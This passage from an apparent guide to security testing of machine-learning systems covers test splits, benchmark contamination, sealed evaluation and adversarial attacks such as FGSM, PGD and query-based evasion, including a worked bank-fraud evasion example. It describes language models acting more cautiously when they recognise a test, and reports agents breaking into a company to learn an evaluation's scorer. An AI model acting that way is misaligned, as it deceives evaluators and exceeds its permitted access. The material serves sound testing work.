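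Kan and colleagues propose three rules. Every training app must be older than every test app. Harmless and malicious apps must come from the same periods, or the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in the wild, which they put at roughly 10% for Android in those years. The last rule has a large effect on the measured score. When they trained Drebin on data that were 90% malware, it scored 0.39 on later apps if 10% of these were malicious and 0.80 if 90% were.

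An invalid split can lower a detector's score as well as raise it. In the middle row of the table, where the split breaks the rule about periods, Drebin did worse than in the realistic test. A tester therefore can't correct the result of an invalid split by lowering the score a little.

Newer detectors have the same problem as these two older ones. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CL-Malware, a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. In *McNdroid* (2026), all the detectors trained on 2013 apps did best on test data similar to their training data and much worse on apps from later years, although the most distant years were not always the hardest. *AndroTruth* (2025) found a substantial drop in performance for classifiers that identify a malicious app's family, even though every family in the test also occurred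 in training.

*Moirae* also presents a detector, a group of AI agents that need no training on malware samples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% for all five years. That is encouraging, but an agent's underlying model may be newer than the apps. If its training text included reports about malware from 2021, the test broke the first rule, and the dates of the apps wouldn't reveal it.

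Even data sets that follow all three rules can give different results. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors on two such data sets covering the same years, and all five did consistently better on one than on the other. Part of the problem is deciding how old an app is. One common timestamp records when someone last changed the app's code, and attackers can easily forge it. The date an app reached a market is better for modelling what that market's users faced, since old malware often reappears years later.

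The choice of years also affects the results. When Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on one year and tested it on the next, its F1 score, averaged over the test period, ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 on one of the data sets, depending on the pair of years. They recommend repeating the test over several pairs and reporting the mean and the spread.

Chow and colleagues credit Arp and colleagues' *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* with showing that a detector can learn to recognise an app's market instead of malicious behaviour. They trained detectors on harmless apps from one source and malware from another, using Google Play and a group of smaller markets as the two sources. Drebin scored 0.90 on test data with the same arrangement, but 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test data. A tester of language models can make the same mistake by taking the attacks from an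 online forum and the benign controls from customer emails, because a filter could then pass by recognising forum style.

A time split requires data with reliable dates over a long enough period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that data collected at a single moment cannot show how a detector ages, however it is split. Even a correct time split only covers changes that have already happened, and attackers may change more next year.

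### Public benchmarks that end up in training data

Language models learn from text collected across the web, so a published test set may accidentally become training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test data can contaminate training data. Developers' software may copy the benchmark's files from the web. It may also copy blog posts or teaching materials that discuss the questions. Data sets for later training may include similar questions and answers. Some developers add benchmark items on purpose to raise their scores. Paraphrases and translations also count as contamination.

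Contamination of an attack benchmark will probably make the attack success rate too low, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests. How often this happens is hard to say. *OpenAnt* (2026), which describes a tool for finding software vulnerabilities, argues that language models have probably trained on well-known public security benchmarks such as Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark. This is a reasonable inference, since anyone can download them, but it isn't a measurement. *OpenAnt* also cites work in which models did much worse on vulnerabilities from real software than on synthetic benchmarks. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but real vulnerabilities may also be harder to find, and synthetic code can contain patterns that reveal the answer.

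Some general benchmarks have shown very high measured rates of leakage into training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a 2020 analysis that flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks used to evaluate GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It also warns that restricting access may not be enough, since test items can spread through collections of other data sets or through one model's outputs when developers use them to train another. These findings don't show how far attack benchmarks have leaked, but attack benchmarks can leak in the same ways.

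According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), no single method detects every kind of contamination. One method looks for rephrased items by using a strong language model to compare the benchmark with the training data. This is expensive, depends on the quality of that model, and requires training data that outside assessors rarely get to see. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that any report of "no contamination detected" state which method was used and with what access, along with the method's false positives and the time between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's training data. Canary strings help only if copies of the benchmark keep the string and developers look for it.

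An outside assessor can also write new attacks to the same specification as the public ones and compare how often each set succeeds. Suppose 4% of the public attacks succeed and 15% of the new ones do. The model's training data may have included the public attacks, or the new ones may be stronger. To find out which, the assessor can run both sets on an older model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If both sets succeed about equally often on that model, contamination becomes the more likely explanation. The comparison needs enough cases to rule out chance, and it won't work if the older model is so weak that nearly every attack succeeds.

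### A four-way partition

Training a model on attacks can make it more resistant to them. This is called adversarial training, though people who work on security often call it hardening. It becomes a problem when developers test the resulting model with the same attacks. A sensible arrangement divides the data into four parts.

| Part | Who may see it | What it is for | What a good score on it shows |
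|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers | Teaching the ordinary task | Almost nothing about security |
| Attacks for hardening | Developers | Training the model, or writing filters, to resist attacks | That the hardening had some effect |
| Attacks for development | Developers, who do not train on them | Comparing versions and choosing settings | Something about resistance, but less each time they use it |
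| Sealed test set | The assessor | Final assessment | Resistance to the kinds of attack in the set |

Each set of attacks needs its own benign controls. Developers also keep their ordinary validation set, and the assessor needs a representative test set in addition to the sealed attacks.

Separating development attacks from the sealed set is useful even when nobody trains on either, because developers also learn from scores. Suppose they build 20 versions of the email assistant, and attacks succeed against each version 10% of the time. They run all 20 on the same 150 cases and keep the version with the best score. If the versions fail on different cases by chance, the winner will typically show an attack success rate of about 5% or 6%, although it is no better than the others. On a fresh set of cases, its rate would be about 10% again.

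The assessor also has to decide how different the sealed attacks should be from those used in training. Brown and colleagues mention a form of cross-validation in which the developer holds out whole categories of data instead of random items. The email assistant's developers could harden it against three of the five attack families and leave the other two for the sealed set. The assessor would then report separate success rates for known and unknown families. If attacks from the unknown families succeed far more often, the assistant has probably learned to resist only particular styles of attack, much like the image classifier that had learned only one rotation.

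This check depends on how the assessor sorted the attacks. The assessor may put instructions in email attachments and instructions in email bodies in different families, but a system that resists one may easily resist the other. Holding out families also prevents developers from hardening the system against those attacks. The assessor can reduce this problem by handing over the sealed attacks after the final test and writing new ones for the next. Items can move from the sealed set to development, and from there to hardening, but not in the other direction.

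### Sealed testing in practice

Brown and colleagues describe three ways to avoid testing a model on data it was trained on. The evaluator can make a new test set each time. The developer can receive the inputs without the labels and return the model's answers for scoring. Or the developer can hand over the model, so that the evaluator can run the test without sharing the data. They consider test data no longer unseen once a developer has received them, even if the developer promises not to train on them.

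Withholding the labels protects a security test less well than an ordinary test, because the secret is mostly the attack itself rather than the right answer. A developer who receives 300 hostile emails without labels can still read them and build a defence. The same problem arises when an assessor tests a model over the internet, because the attacks pass through the provider's computers, which may store them. An assessor who can't get a copy of the model should at least have a written agreement on what the provider keeps, and should treat the attacks as partly exposed afterwards.

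In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a working example of sealed testing in which it tests models in a closed environment. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two groups of participants. Data providers contribute an original data set that others cannot access and a task to perform on it, and they receive measurements of how leading models do. Model providers find out how their models compare with others on the same data. NIST scores the models and publishes each one's results with a measure of uncertainty. On its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, NIST says it will protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

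The programme started with three tests and results from one model, though NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks. These first tests measure performance, not security. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes one with 641 trials about controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), one with 10,000 about checking variants in human genomes, and one with 3,000 about recognising public-safety events in images. NIST warns against expecting similar results on other data and tasks, so a high score on any of these tests would not be evidence that a model resists attack.

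The same arrangement could hold a static attack set with few changes. Adaptive attacks would be harder to fit in, because the attacker needs to see how the system responds and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. NIST would have to admit human testers or attack programs to the closed environment and give them a budget. If a developer can submit one version after another and see each score, there is also a risk that the sealed set gradually turns into a development set, even though nobody has read the items. An evaluator can limit this by restricting the number of submissions or replacing some of the cases each time.

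### Systems that recognise a test

A test can also fail with perfectly sealed data if the system behaves differently under test. A short note in ETSI's 2024 report tells testers to make sure the system is not designed to recognise a test environment's adversarial inputs and pass by bypassing normal operation. For example, a supplier could add a filter that blocks only known test attacks.

A language model may detect that it is being tested even if nobody designed it to, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Its training data includes a lot of text about AI, including descriptions of how people test it, and a test case may contain clues, such as obviously invented names, a mailbox that is too tidy, or a secret that doesn't look like anything a real firm would write. If the model then behaves more carefully than it would with a real user, the measured attack success rate will be too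 low.

To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, an assessor can write each case in two versions containing the same attack, one resembling a typical test and the other resembling real work. If the attack succeeds more often in the realistic version, the typical test probably makes the model look more secure than it is. Equal success rates don't show that the typical test is accurate, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests or neither. An assessor can also train a simple classifier to distinguish test cases from real traffic. If the classifier succeeds easily, the system under test could probably distinguish them too, and the assessor can use the features that gave the test cases away to make them more realistic.

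Some protections against contamination make this problem worse. A canary string in the body of an email would help a developer keep the email out of training, but it could also reveal to the assistant that the email is part of a test. The assessor should put the string in the stored file and remove it before the assistant reads the email. A sandbox can also reveal the test, for instance if every web address the assistant tries is unreachable.

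An agent may also look for information about its test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Testers therefore need to keep scorers and answer keys where the tested system can't reach them. For the email assistant, the list of secrets and the program that searches for them should be kept on a separate machine. The program can read a copy of the outgoing mail, but the assistant should have no access to the program or its results.

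## Constructing adversarial inputs for classifiers

To attack a classifier, a tester starts from an ordinary input, decides how far an attacker could change it, and searches the permitted changes for one that makes the model misclassify it. We can do this by hand when the classifier has only three features.

Take a classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the input as malicious if the total is above zero. Its weights are $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$. For the malicious input $x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2)$, the score is

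$$w \cdot x = 2(0.3) - 1(0.1) + 0.5(0.2) = 0.6$$

so the classifier correctly flags it. Now let the attacker change each feature by up to 0.2. The attacker does best to lower the first and third features, which have positive weights, and raise the second, which has a negative one. The result is (0.1, 0.3, 0) with a score of −0.1. The score has fallen by 0.7, and the input gets through.

A tester who adds random noise of the same size will probably miss this. If each feature goes up or down by exactly 0.2, there are eight combinations, and only one flips the decision. The next worst combination leaves the score at 0.1. If the noise can take any value between −0.2 and 0.2, the chance of a flip is about 1 in 384.

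The gap between the effects of worst-case and random changes widens as the number of features grows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier gave them all weights of equal size, the worst change of a given size would move the score about 55 times as far as a random change of the same size typically does. Random noise can be used in edge-case testing to show how a model performs with a poor camera, but it badly understates the risk from an attacker.

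### From seed input to test case

The tester first chooses seed inputs, normally from an ordinary labelled test set. An attack means little on an input that the model already gets wrong, so the tester has to decide how to count those inputs. In a small demonstration in the software documentation of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, a model correctly classifies 46 of 50 images (92%) before an attack, which then succeeds on 19 of the 46. The *robust accuracy*, the share of all images the model still gets right under attack, is 27/50, or 54%. The attack success rate is 19/46, or about 41%. The two figures have different denominators, so a report should state which one it gives.

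Next comes the perturbation set. For images, testers usually limit the distance between the seed and the changed input. If δ is the list of changes to the features, the three common distances are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_0 = \text{number of features with } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L0 is the number of features changed, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one feature. The choice of norm affects which attacks count as small. Each of the following changes lowers the example's score from 0.6 to −0.1.

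| Change to the three features | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) | 3 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| (−0.27, +0.13, −0.07) | 3 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| (0, +0.7, 0) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An L-infinity limit of 0.2 allows only the first change. An L0 limit of one feature allows only the last, which is the largest of the three by both other measures.

ETSI treats a small distance between the original and altered inputs as a sign of a good attack, because people are less likely to notice the change. But some changes that people barely notice are large by all three distance measures. For example, shifting a photograph by two pixels changes nearly every pixel value. A tester can define a set of rotated and shifted images by the angle of rotation and the horizontal and vertical shifts. With 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, each image has 775 versions, few enough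 to try them all.

The tester then needs a loss to guide the search. The simplest loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, can't do this because it stays at 0 until the attack has worked. The usual starting point is the cross-entropy loss, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer $y$. This loss rises steadily as that probability falls.

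The tester also decides whether any wrong answer will do (an untargeted attack) or only a particular one (a targeted attack). Untargeted attacks are easier, so a model that withstands them all also withstands the targeted ones. But untargeted attacks can make a model look worse than it is when some errors hardly matter, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

### Searching with gradients

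The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_x L$, is a list of slopes that gives how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate it exactly. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) uses it once and moves every feature by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

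For a targeted attack, the tester replaces $y$ with the wrong label the model should output and subtracts the step instead of adding it. In the three-feature example, the loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of the loss gradient are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.2, FGSM needs only one step to find the change that increases the loss most.

It does so because the model is linear, which makes the direction of the gradient the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, and one large step can go wrong. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

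$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}_{S(x)}\Big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(x_i, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves the result back to the nearest point of the perturbation set *S(x)* if a step has left it. For an L-infinity limit, the projection cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. Starting from the original input with α = 0.05, four steps lower the example's score from 0.6 to 0.425, 0.25, 0.075 and then −0.1. A fifth step would leave the permitted range, and the projection would undo it.

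In practice, PGD starts from a random permitted point, and testers repeat it from several because one search may fail where another succeeds. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives 1,000 as an example of the number of PGD steps. It also describes the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. They suit testers who want to report how far each input is from being misclassified, but they need to measure distance the same way as the claim under test.

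To confirm that an input found by the search is a valid test case, the tester checks that the label still holds, for example by asking people to classify a sample of the changed images. The tester should also save the input, reload it and rerun the model, because image files store pixel values as whole numbers and rounding can cancel a tiny change.

Finally, the tester records the seed, the model version, the distance and its limit, the loss, the number of steps and restarts, and the outcome. The tester also records failed searches, because without them nobody can calculate a success rate or see later that the attack stopped after 20 steps.

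### Attackers who can only query the model

Most outside attackers can't calculate a model's gradients because they can't see its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues list black-box evasion as a separate class of attack, and the attacker's method depends on what the model returns.

| What the attacker can see | How the search works |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Calculate gradients and follow them |
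| A score for each possible answer | Estimate gradients from pairs of queries, or try random changes and keep those that help |
| Only the final answer | Start from a heavily changed input that the model gets wrong, then move towards the seed while the answer stays wrong |
| Nothing | Attack a substitute model and try the results on the real one |

Estimating a gradient is simple but can take many queries. In the three-feature example, raising the first feature by 0.01 gives a score of 0.62 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.58. Dividing the difference in scores, 0.04, by the distance between the two points, 0.02, gives the first weight, 2. At two queries per feature, six queries are enough to recover all three weights. A small image has 3,072 numbers, so one gradient would take 6,144 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. ZOO, one of the attacks that ETSI describes, reduces the number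 of queries by estimating the slope for a few randomly chosen features at a time.

Other attacks do not use gradients. Square Attack changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. ETSI rates its query efficiency as low in a summary table but high in the text, so a tester would do better to count the queries the attack needs on the model being tested.

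The query budget should be based on the threat model. If a service locks an account after 500 requests, an attack that needs 50,000 requests is realistic only for someone with at least a hundred accounts. An assessor with access to the parameters should also run a white-box test, which has no query limit.

### Stored attacks and the limits of transfer

An attacker who can't query the target model has to rely on attacks on a substitute transferring to it. ETSI's case for a database of adversarial samples also depends on this transfer, which ETSI says occurs between models with different architectures and between models trained on different data.

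The three-feature example shows how the database can fail. Suppose a second classifier has the weights (1, 2, 0.5). It also gives the original input a score of 0.6, so the two models agree. The attack stored from the first model, (0.1, 0.3, 0), raises the second model's score to 0.7. Lowering all three features by 0.2 brings the score down to −0.1, so the second model is just as vulnerable as the first, but to a different change in the input. A tester who relied on the stored attack would wrongly conclude that the second model resists attack.

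Tramèr and colleagues found in real evaluations that transfer attacks work well only when the substitute model is very similar to the target. Using the same architecture isn't enough, because two networks trained from different random seeds can learn quite different internal representations. By their account, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so they can't disprove a claim of about 50% robust accuracy or less. If a developer claims 50% and a stored set of adversarial images fools the model on 40% of them, the result is consistent with the claim, even if a direct attack would fool the model on nearly all the images.

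Transfer attacks can be powerful when the substitute model is similar enough to the target. One defence on the RobustBench leaderboard adds a block to an existing robust model. The defended model's accuracy was 71.28% under standard attacks on the complete model, and fell to 64.20% when evaluators added attacks computed on the original model.

ETSI's argument therefore justifies a database for quick checks after each update, but not as a replacement for attacking the model directly.

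### Defences that failed under adaptive attack

Research on image classifiers has long shown the risk of testing with weak attacks. Researchers often publish a defence and show that known attacks fail against it, but others then break it with an attack designed specifically for it.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradients that a defence has made useless for guiding a search. Attacks that followed these gradients failed, but the adversarial inputs still existed.

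Some of the defences included a step for which no useful gradient exists, such as an image clean-up filter. Athalye and colleagues ran the filter as usual but calculated the gradient as though the filter had returned the image unchanged, which was accurate enough for the attack to work. Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, and for these they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, leaving them with accuracies between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh, which kept an accuracy of 55%.

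The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. One, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten categories. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for this defence.

They also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons. A tester can check for most of them in an afternoon:

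- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack that only queries the model does better than one that uses its gradients.
- Random search finds adversarial inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- The attack falls short of 100% success even with no limit on the changes, although an attacker could then replace the whole image.

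By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test against adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But when Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, all thirteen turned out to be much weaker than claimed, and existing techniques were enough to show this. Often the original evaluators had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the one they were testing.

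One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is valid only in a very small region. Its designers tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and with a transfer attack. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version that also used adversarial training.

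Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. It seemed to find adversarial images only by luck, so they plotted the loss around a few images and found a series of jagged plateaus. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each of 100 steps, which smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training had worked worse with the defence than it would have without it.

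An attack can also fail because it uses the wrong loss. One detector added noise to each image and rejected the image if the model's scores shifted suspiciously. Its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Ordinary PGD makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong answer, which the detector could recognise. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another category. The best version of this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the images.

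A third defence drew random numbers each time it classified an image. Its accuracy dropped under almost any repeated attack, and the researchers found that it misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore send the same image repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake. If each try is independent and has a 5% chance of error, 50 tries give a 92% chance of at least one error. Checking that the attacker stays within a distance limit would not reveal this weakness, because the image is unchanged.

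*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of defences that adaptive attacks later break. Adversarial training holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Some other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually doesn't cover even all the changes that are too small for people to notice.

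### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an attack for each defence takes skill and time, and two teams may design different attacks for the same defence. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) partly addresses these problems with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

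Using several different attacks helps because some models resist one attack completely but not the others. Even when two attacks have the same success rate, they may succeed on different images, so together they can lower the model's accuracy more than either would alone. In the RobustBench demonstration with 50 images, ordinary PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 58%. One of AutoAttack's components reduced it to 54%, a difference of only two images, without the tester adjusting anything.

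The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, explains that models are excluded if they have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation procedure for each input. These features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

Tramèr and colleagues say nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. RobustBench accepts that adaptive tests are valuable but argues that a standard test can estimate robustness accurately if the rules restrict which models may enter. The leaderboard's organisers also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, so that developers don't merely adapt their defences to AutoAttack.

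As of April 2026, the leaderboard for L-infinity changes to CIFAR-10 images listed 98 defended models. The best known attack reduced accuracy to more than 0.3 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure for only five of them.

| Defended model | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under best known attack | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Attacks computed on the model it was built from |
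| MeanSparse (largest version) | 75.28% | 73.10% | PGD with an approximated gradient |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Many more restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but it ranks second after the adaptive test. Few models show large gaps between the two tests, which is encouraging for AutoAttack, but for many of the other models this may only mean that nobody has tried a custom attack. AutoAttack is a sensible minimum test for any image classifier, and failing it is enough to show that a model is weak. Testing a claim that a *new* defence works also requires an adaptive attack.

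The most robust model listed in April 2026 came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly, and 73.71% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. An undefended model on the same list classifies 94.78% of ordinary images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The best robust accuracy in late 2020 was 65.87%, so it rose by about eight points in four years. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best robust accuracy is about 42.7%.

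Progress on the list seems to have stopped since then. In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' model first, and in July, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted the same 98 models, the newest of them from 2024. The method may have reached its limits, or researchers may have moved on to language models and stopped submitting entries.

Results that mention AutoAttack are not always comparable with those on the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out FAB on the grounds that it was too weak to matter, and its figures were about half a point higher than the official ones. That difference is harmless if readers know about it, but it is larger than the gap between some neighbouring entries.

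### Inputs that have to work in the real world

A slightly altered photograph is still a photograph, but a slightly altered program or payment record may be something that could not exist. Limiting the distance between the altered input and the original does not prevent this.

A malware detector usually converts each file into a list of features, such as which permissions an app requests. A gradient attack changes this list, but the attacker has to deliver a file. Permissions are either present or absent, so a change of 0.2 has no meaning. Adding a permission is easy, but removing one may stop the malware from working. Features can also depend on one another. For example, code that reads the contacts list needs permission to do so.

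The tester therefore has to build the changed file, run it in a sandbox, and compare its actions with those of the original before testing the detector on it. The seeds need to be files whose harmful behaviour shows up in the sandbox. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox, so the two files would appear to match even if the change had broken the malware.

Counting only working files can greatly reduce an attack's measured success rate. Suppose a gradient attack on the feature lists of 500 malicious files gets 450 past the detector. The tester can build real files for 200 of the 450, and 150 of these still do their damage. The attack success rate is then 30% instead of 90%. The 30% may be too low, because the search did not look for changes that an attacker could build. A better search would try only real edits to the file. It could also make much larger edits, since appending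 a megabyte of unused data is a huge change by any distance measure but doesn't affect what most programs do.

The constraints on payments are different. For example, a bank might block a transfer if its fraud score is 4 or more. The score is the amount in euros divided by 250, plus 2 if the customer has never paid this recipient, plus 1 at night, minus 0.5 for each year the account has existed. A thief who has taken over a two-year-old account tries to send €900 to a new recipient at night.

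| Attempt | Score | Could the thief do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original transfer | 5.6, blocked | Yes |
| Account age changed to six years | 3.6, allowed | No, the bank keeps that record |
| Same transfer by day | 4.6, blocked | Yes |
| €650 by day | 3.6, allowed | Yes, but for €250 less |
| €1 by day, then €900 the next day | 1.0 and 2.6, both allowed | Yes, if the owner doesn't notice in time |

A search that treated all four features alike might change the account's age and report a weakness that no thief could use. Freezing every feature that the attacker doesn't control would prevent this, but a tester might also freeze "new recipient" because the thief can't edit the bank's payment history directly. The test would then miss the attack in the last row, in which the thief changes that history by making a payment.

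The tester should therefore describe the perturbation set as actions that the attacker can take, and let the bank's own software calculate the features from them. Someone who knows how payments work should review the list of actions. The €650 transfer counts as a success if the thief's stated goal is to steal anything at all, but not if it is to move the full €900.

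## Constructing edge cases and measuring coverage

The thief in the payment example has to alter the transfer to get it past the bank's model. Other attackers can leave the input alone and choose a moment when the model is already unreliable. Suppose a warehouse camera's model raises an alarm when it detects a person in the yard at night. It detects 99% of intruders on clear nights but only 40% in fog, and five nights a year are foggy. If break-ins were spread evenly over the year, the model would detect about 98% of them. A burglar who waits for fog escapes detection 60% of the time, without knowing anything about how the model works. One who can't wait may be able to make the model equally unreliable by smearing the lens or shining a torch at it.

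A tester builds an adversarial input by searching for the worst change to a seed input, usually with gradients. Testing edge cases involves listing rare conditions, such as fog, and measuring how often the model fails under each. A model can do well in fog but fail on a calculated change that nobody would notice, or the reverse. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a test set of only adversarial inputs can miss failures on difficult ordinary inputs that no attack method would generate. They recommend a mixture of ordinary, boundary, corner and adversarial cases.

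### Collecting rare cases and corrupting ordinary ones

Real examples of a rare condition are the most convincing test cases, but they accumulate slowly. A year of recordings from the warehouse contains five foggy nights. These might provide 5,000 images, but images from the same night are so similar that the tester effectively has only five examples of fog. Incident reports and user complaints are another source, although they leave out failures that nobody noticed, such as an intrusion that set off no alarm.

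*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a set of guidelines by engineers from French transport and aerospace companies, recommends collecting data with equipment as close as possible to what the system will use. It also recommends that operating conditions appear in their expected proportions when a test measures operational performance. A set with enough fog to be informative doesn't match those proportions, so the tester should keep it separate from the representative test set and report a result for each condition. The guidelines also recommend removing outliers, but define them as data irrelevant to the system's operation, so a foggy image from the yard stays in.

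When there are no more real cases to use, a tester can corrupt ordinary inputs. The best-known example is ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applies simulated noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression to a standard set of photographs. The main benchmark has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, so each photograph has 75 altered versions. Testers can use the levels to find where a model begins to fail. In *SwordBench* (2026), for instance, Gaussian noise visibly reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a model that links images and text, from level 3, and shot noise did so from level 4.

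Researchers often summarise the results as the mean corruption error, which *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses. Write $E(f,c)$ for the error rate of model $f$ under corruption $c$, averaged over the levels of severity, $b$ for a baseline model, and $C$ for the set of corruption types. Then

$$\text{mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{E(f,c)}{E(b,c)}$$

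Suppose a model gets 20% of foggy images wrong where the baseline gets 40% wrong, and 60% of images with glare where the baseline gets 50% wrong. The ratios of its error rate to the baseline's are 0.5 and 1.2, and their mean is 0.85. By this average the model looks better than the baseline, but it is worse under glare, which a burglar could deliberately cause with a torch. In a security assessment, the tester should therefore report the results for every type of corruption and highlight the worst.

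Developers can also train a model on the benchmark's own corruptions. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) cites earlier work which showed that such training can overfit to particular types and introduced ten new ones in a data set called ImageNet-C-bar. *BIRD* (2025) separates training corruptions from test corruptions by using four extra types included in the benchmark's original code, one from each category. It trains models to resist the main types, then uses the extra four to test how well that resistance transfers to other models.

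ImageNet-C has become easier for current models, and recent ones average close to 60% accuracy or more on it, according to *LAION-C* (2025). That paper introduces a successor, also called LAION-C, which distinguishes models better because their scores are much lower and more spread out. It is meant for models trained on web images, which probably include many blurred and noisy ones. ImageNet-C's corruption programs remain useful because testers can apply them to any images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still tests on ImageNet-C and applies its 15 corruptions to several other data sets, including street scenes.

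Some newer benchmarks select the images as well as the corruptions. The benchmark in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) favours images on which corruption changes the models' answers, such as maps, charts and pictures containing text. Selecting images this way gives a tester more failures to study for the same effort, but it also raises the error rate, so the result doesn't estimate the rate a buyer would see in use.

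### Simulators and generative models

A simulator can produce conditions that would be dangerous or expensive to stage, such as a child running in front of a car at dusk. The tester sets up the scene and so knows the right answer without anyone labeling the images. The tester can also vary settings such as the position of the sun continuously. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) describes a tool that first tries selected combinations of discrete settings and then searches the continuous ones for values at which the car breaks a safety requirement. This search suits security testing because an attacker also looks for the worst setting.

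With a generative model, the tester can describe a scene in words and get hundreds of pictures of it. These may look more realistic than simulated ones, but their labels are less certain, because the model may have left out a person the tester asked for. Someone has to check the pictures, or at least a sample. The model may also fail to produce the scenes the tester needs. If its training data contained few pictures of people half hidden by fog, its pictures of such a scene will probably be too clear or wrong.

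### Fuzzing, metamorphic and differential testing

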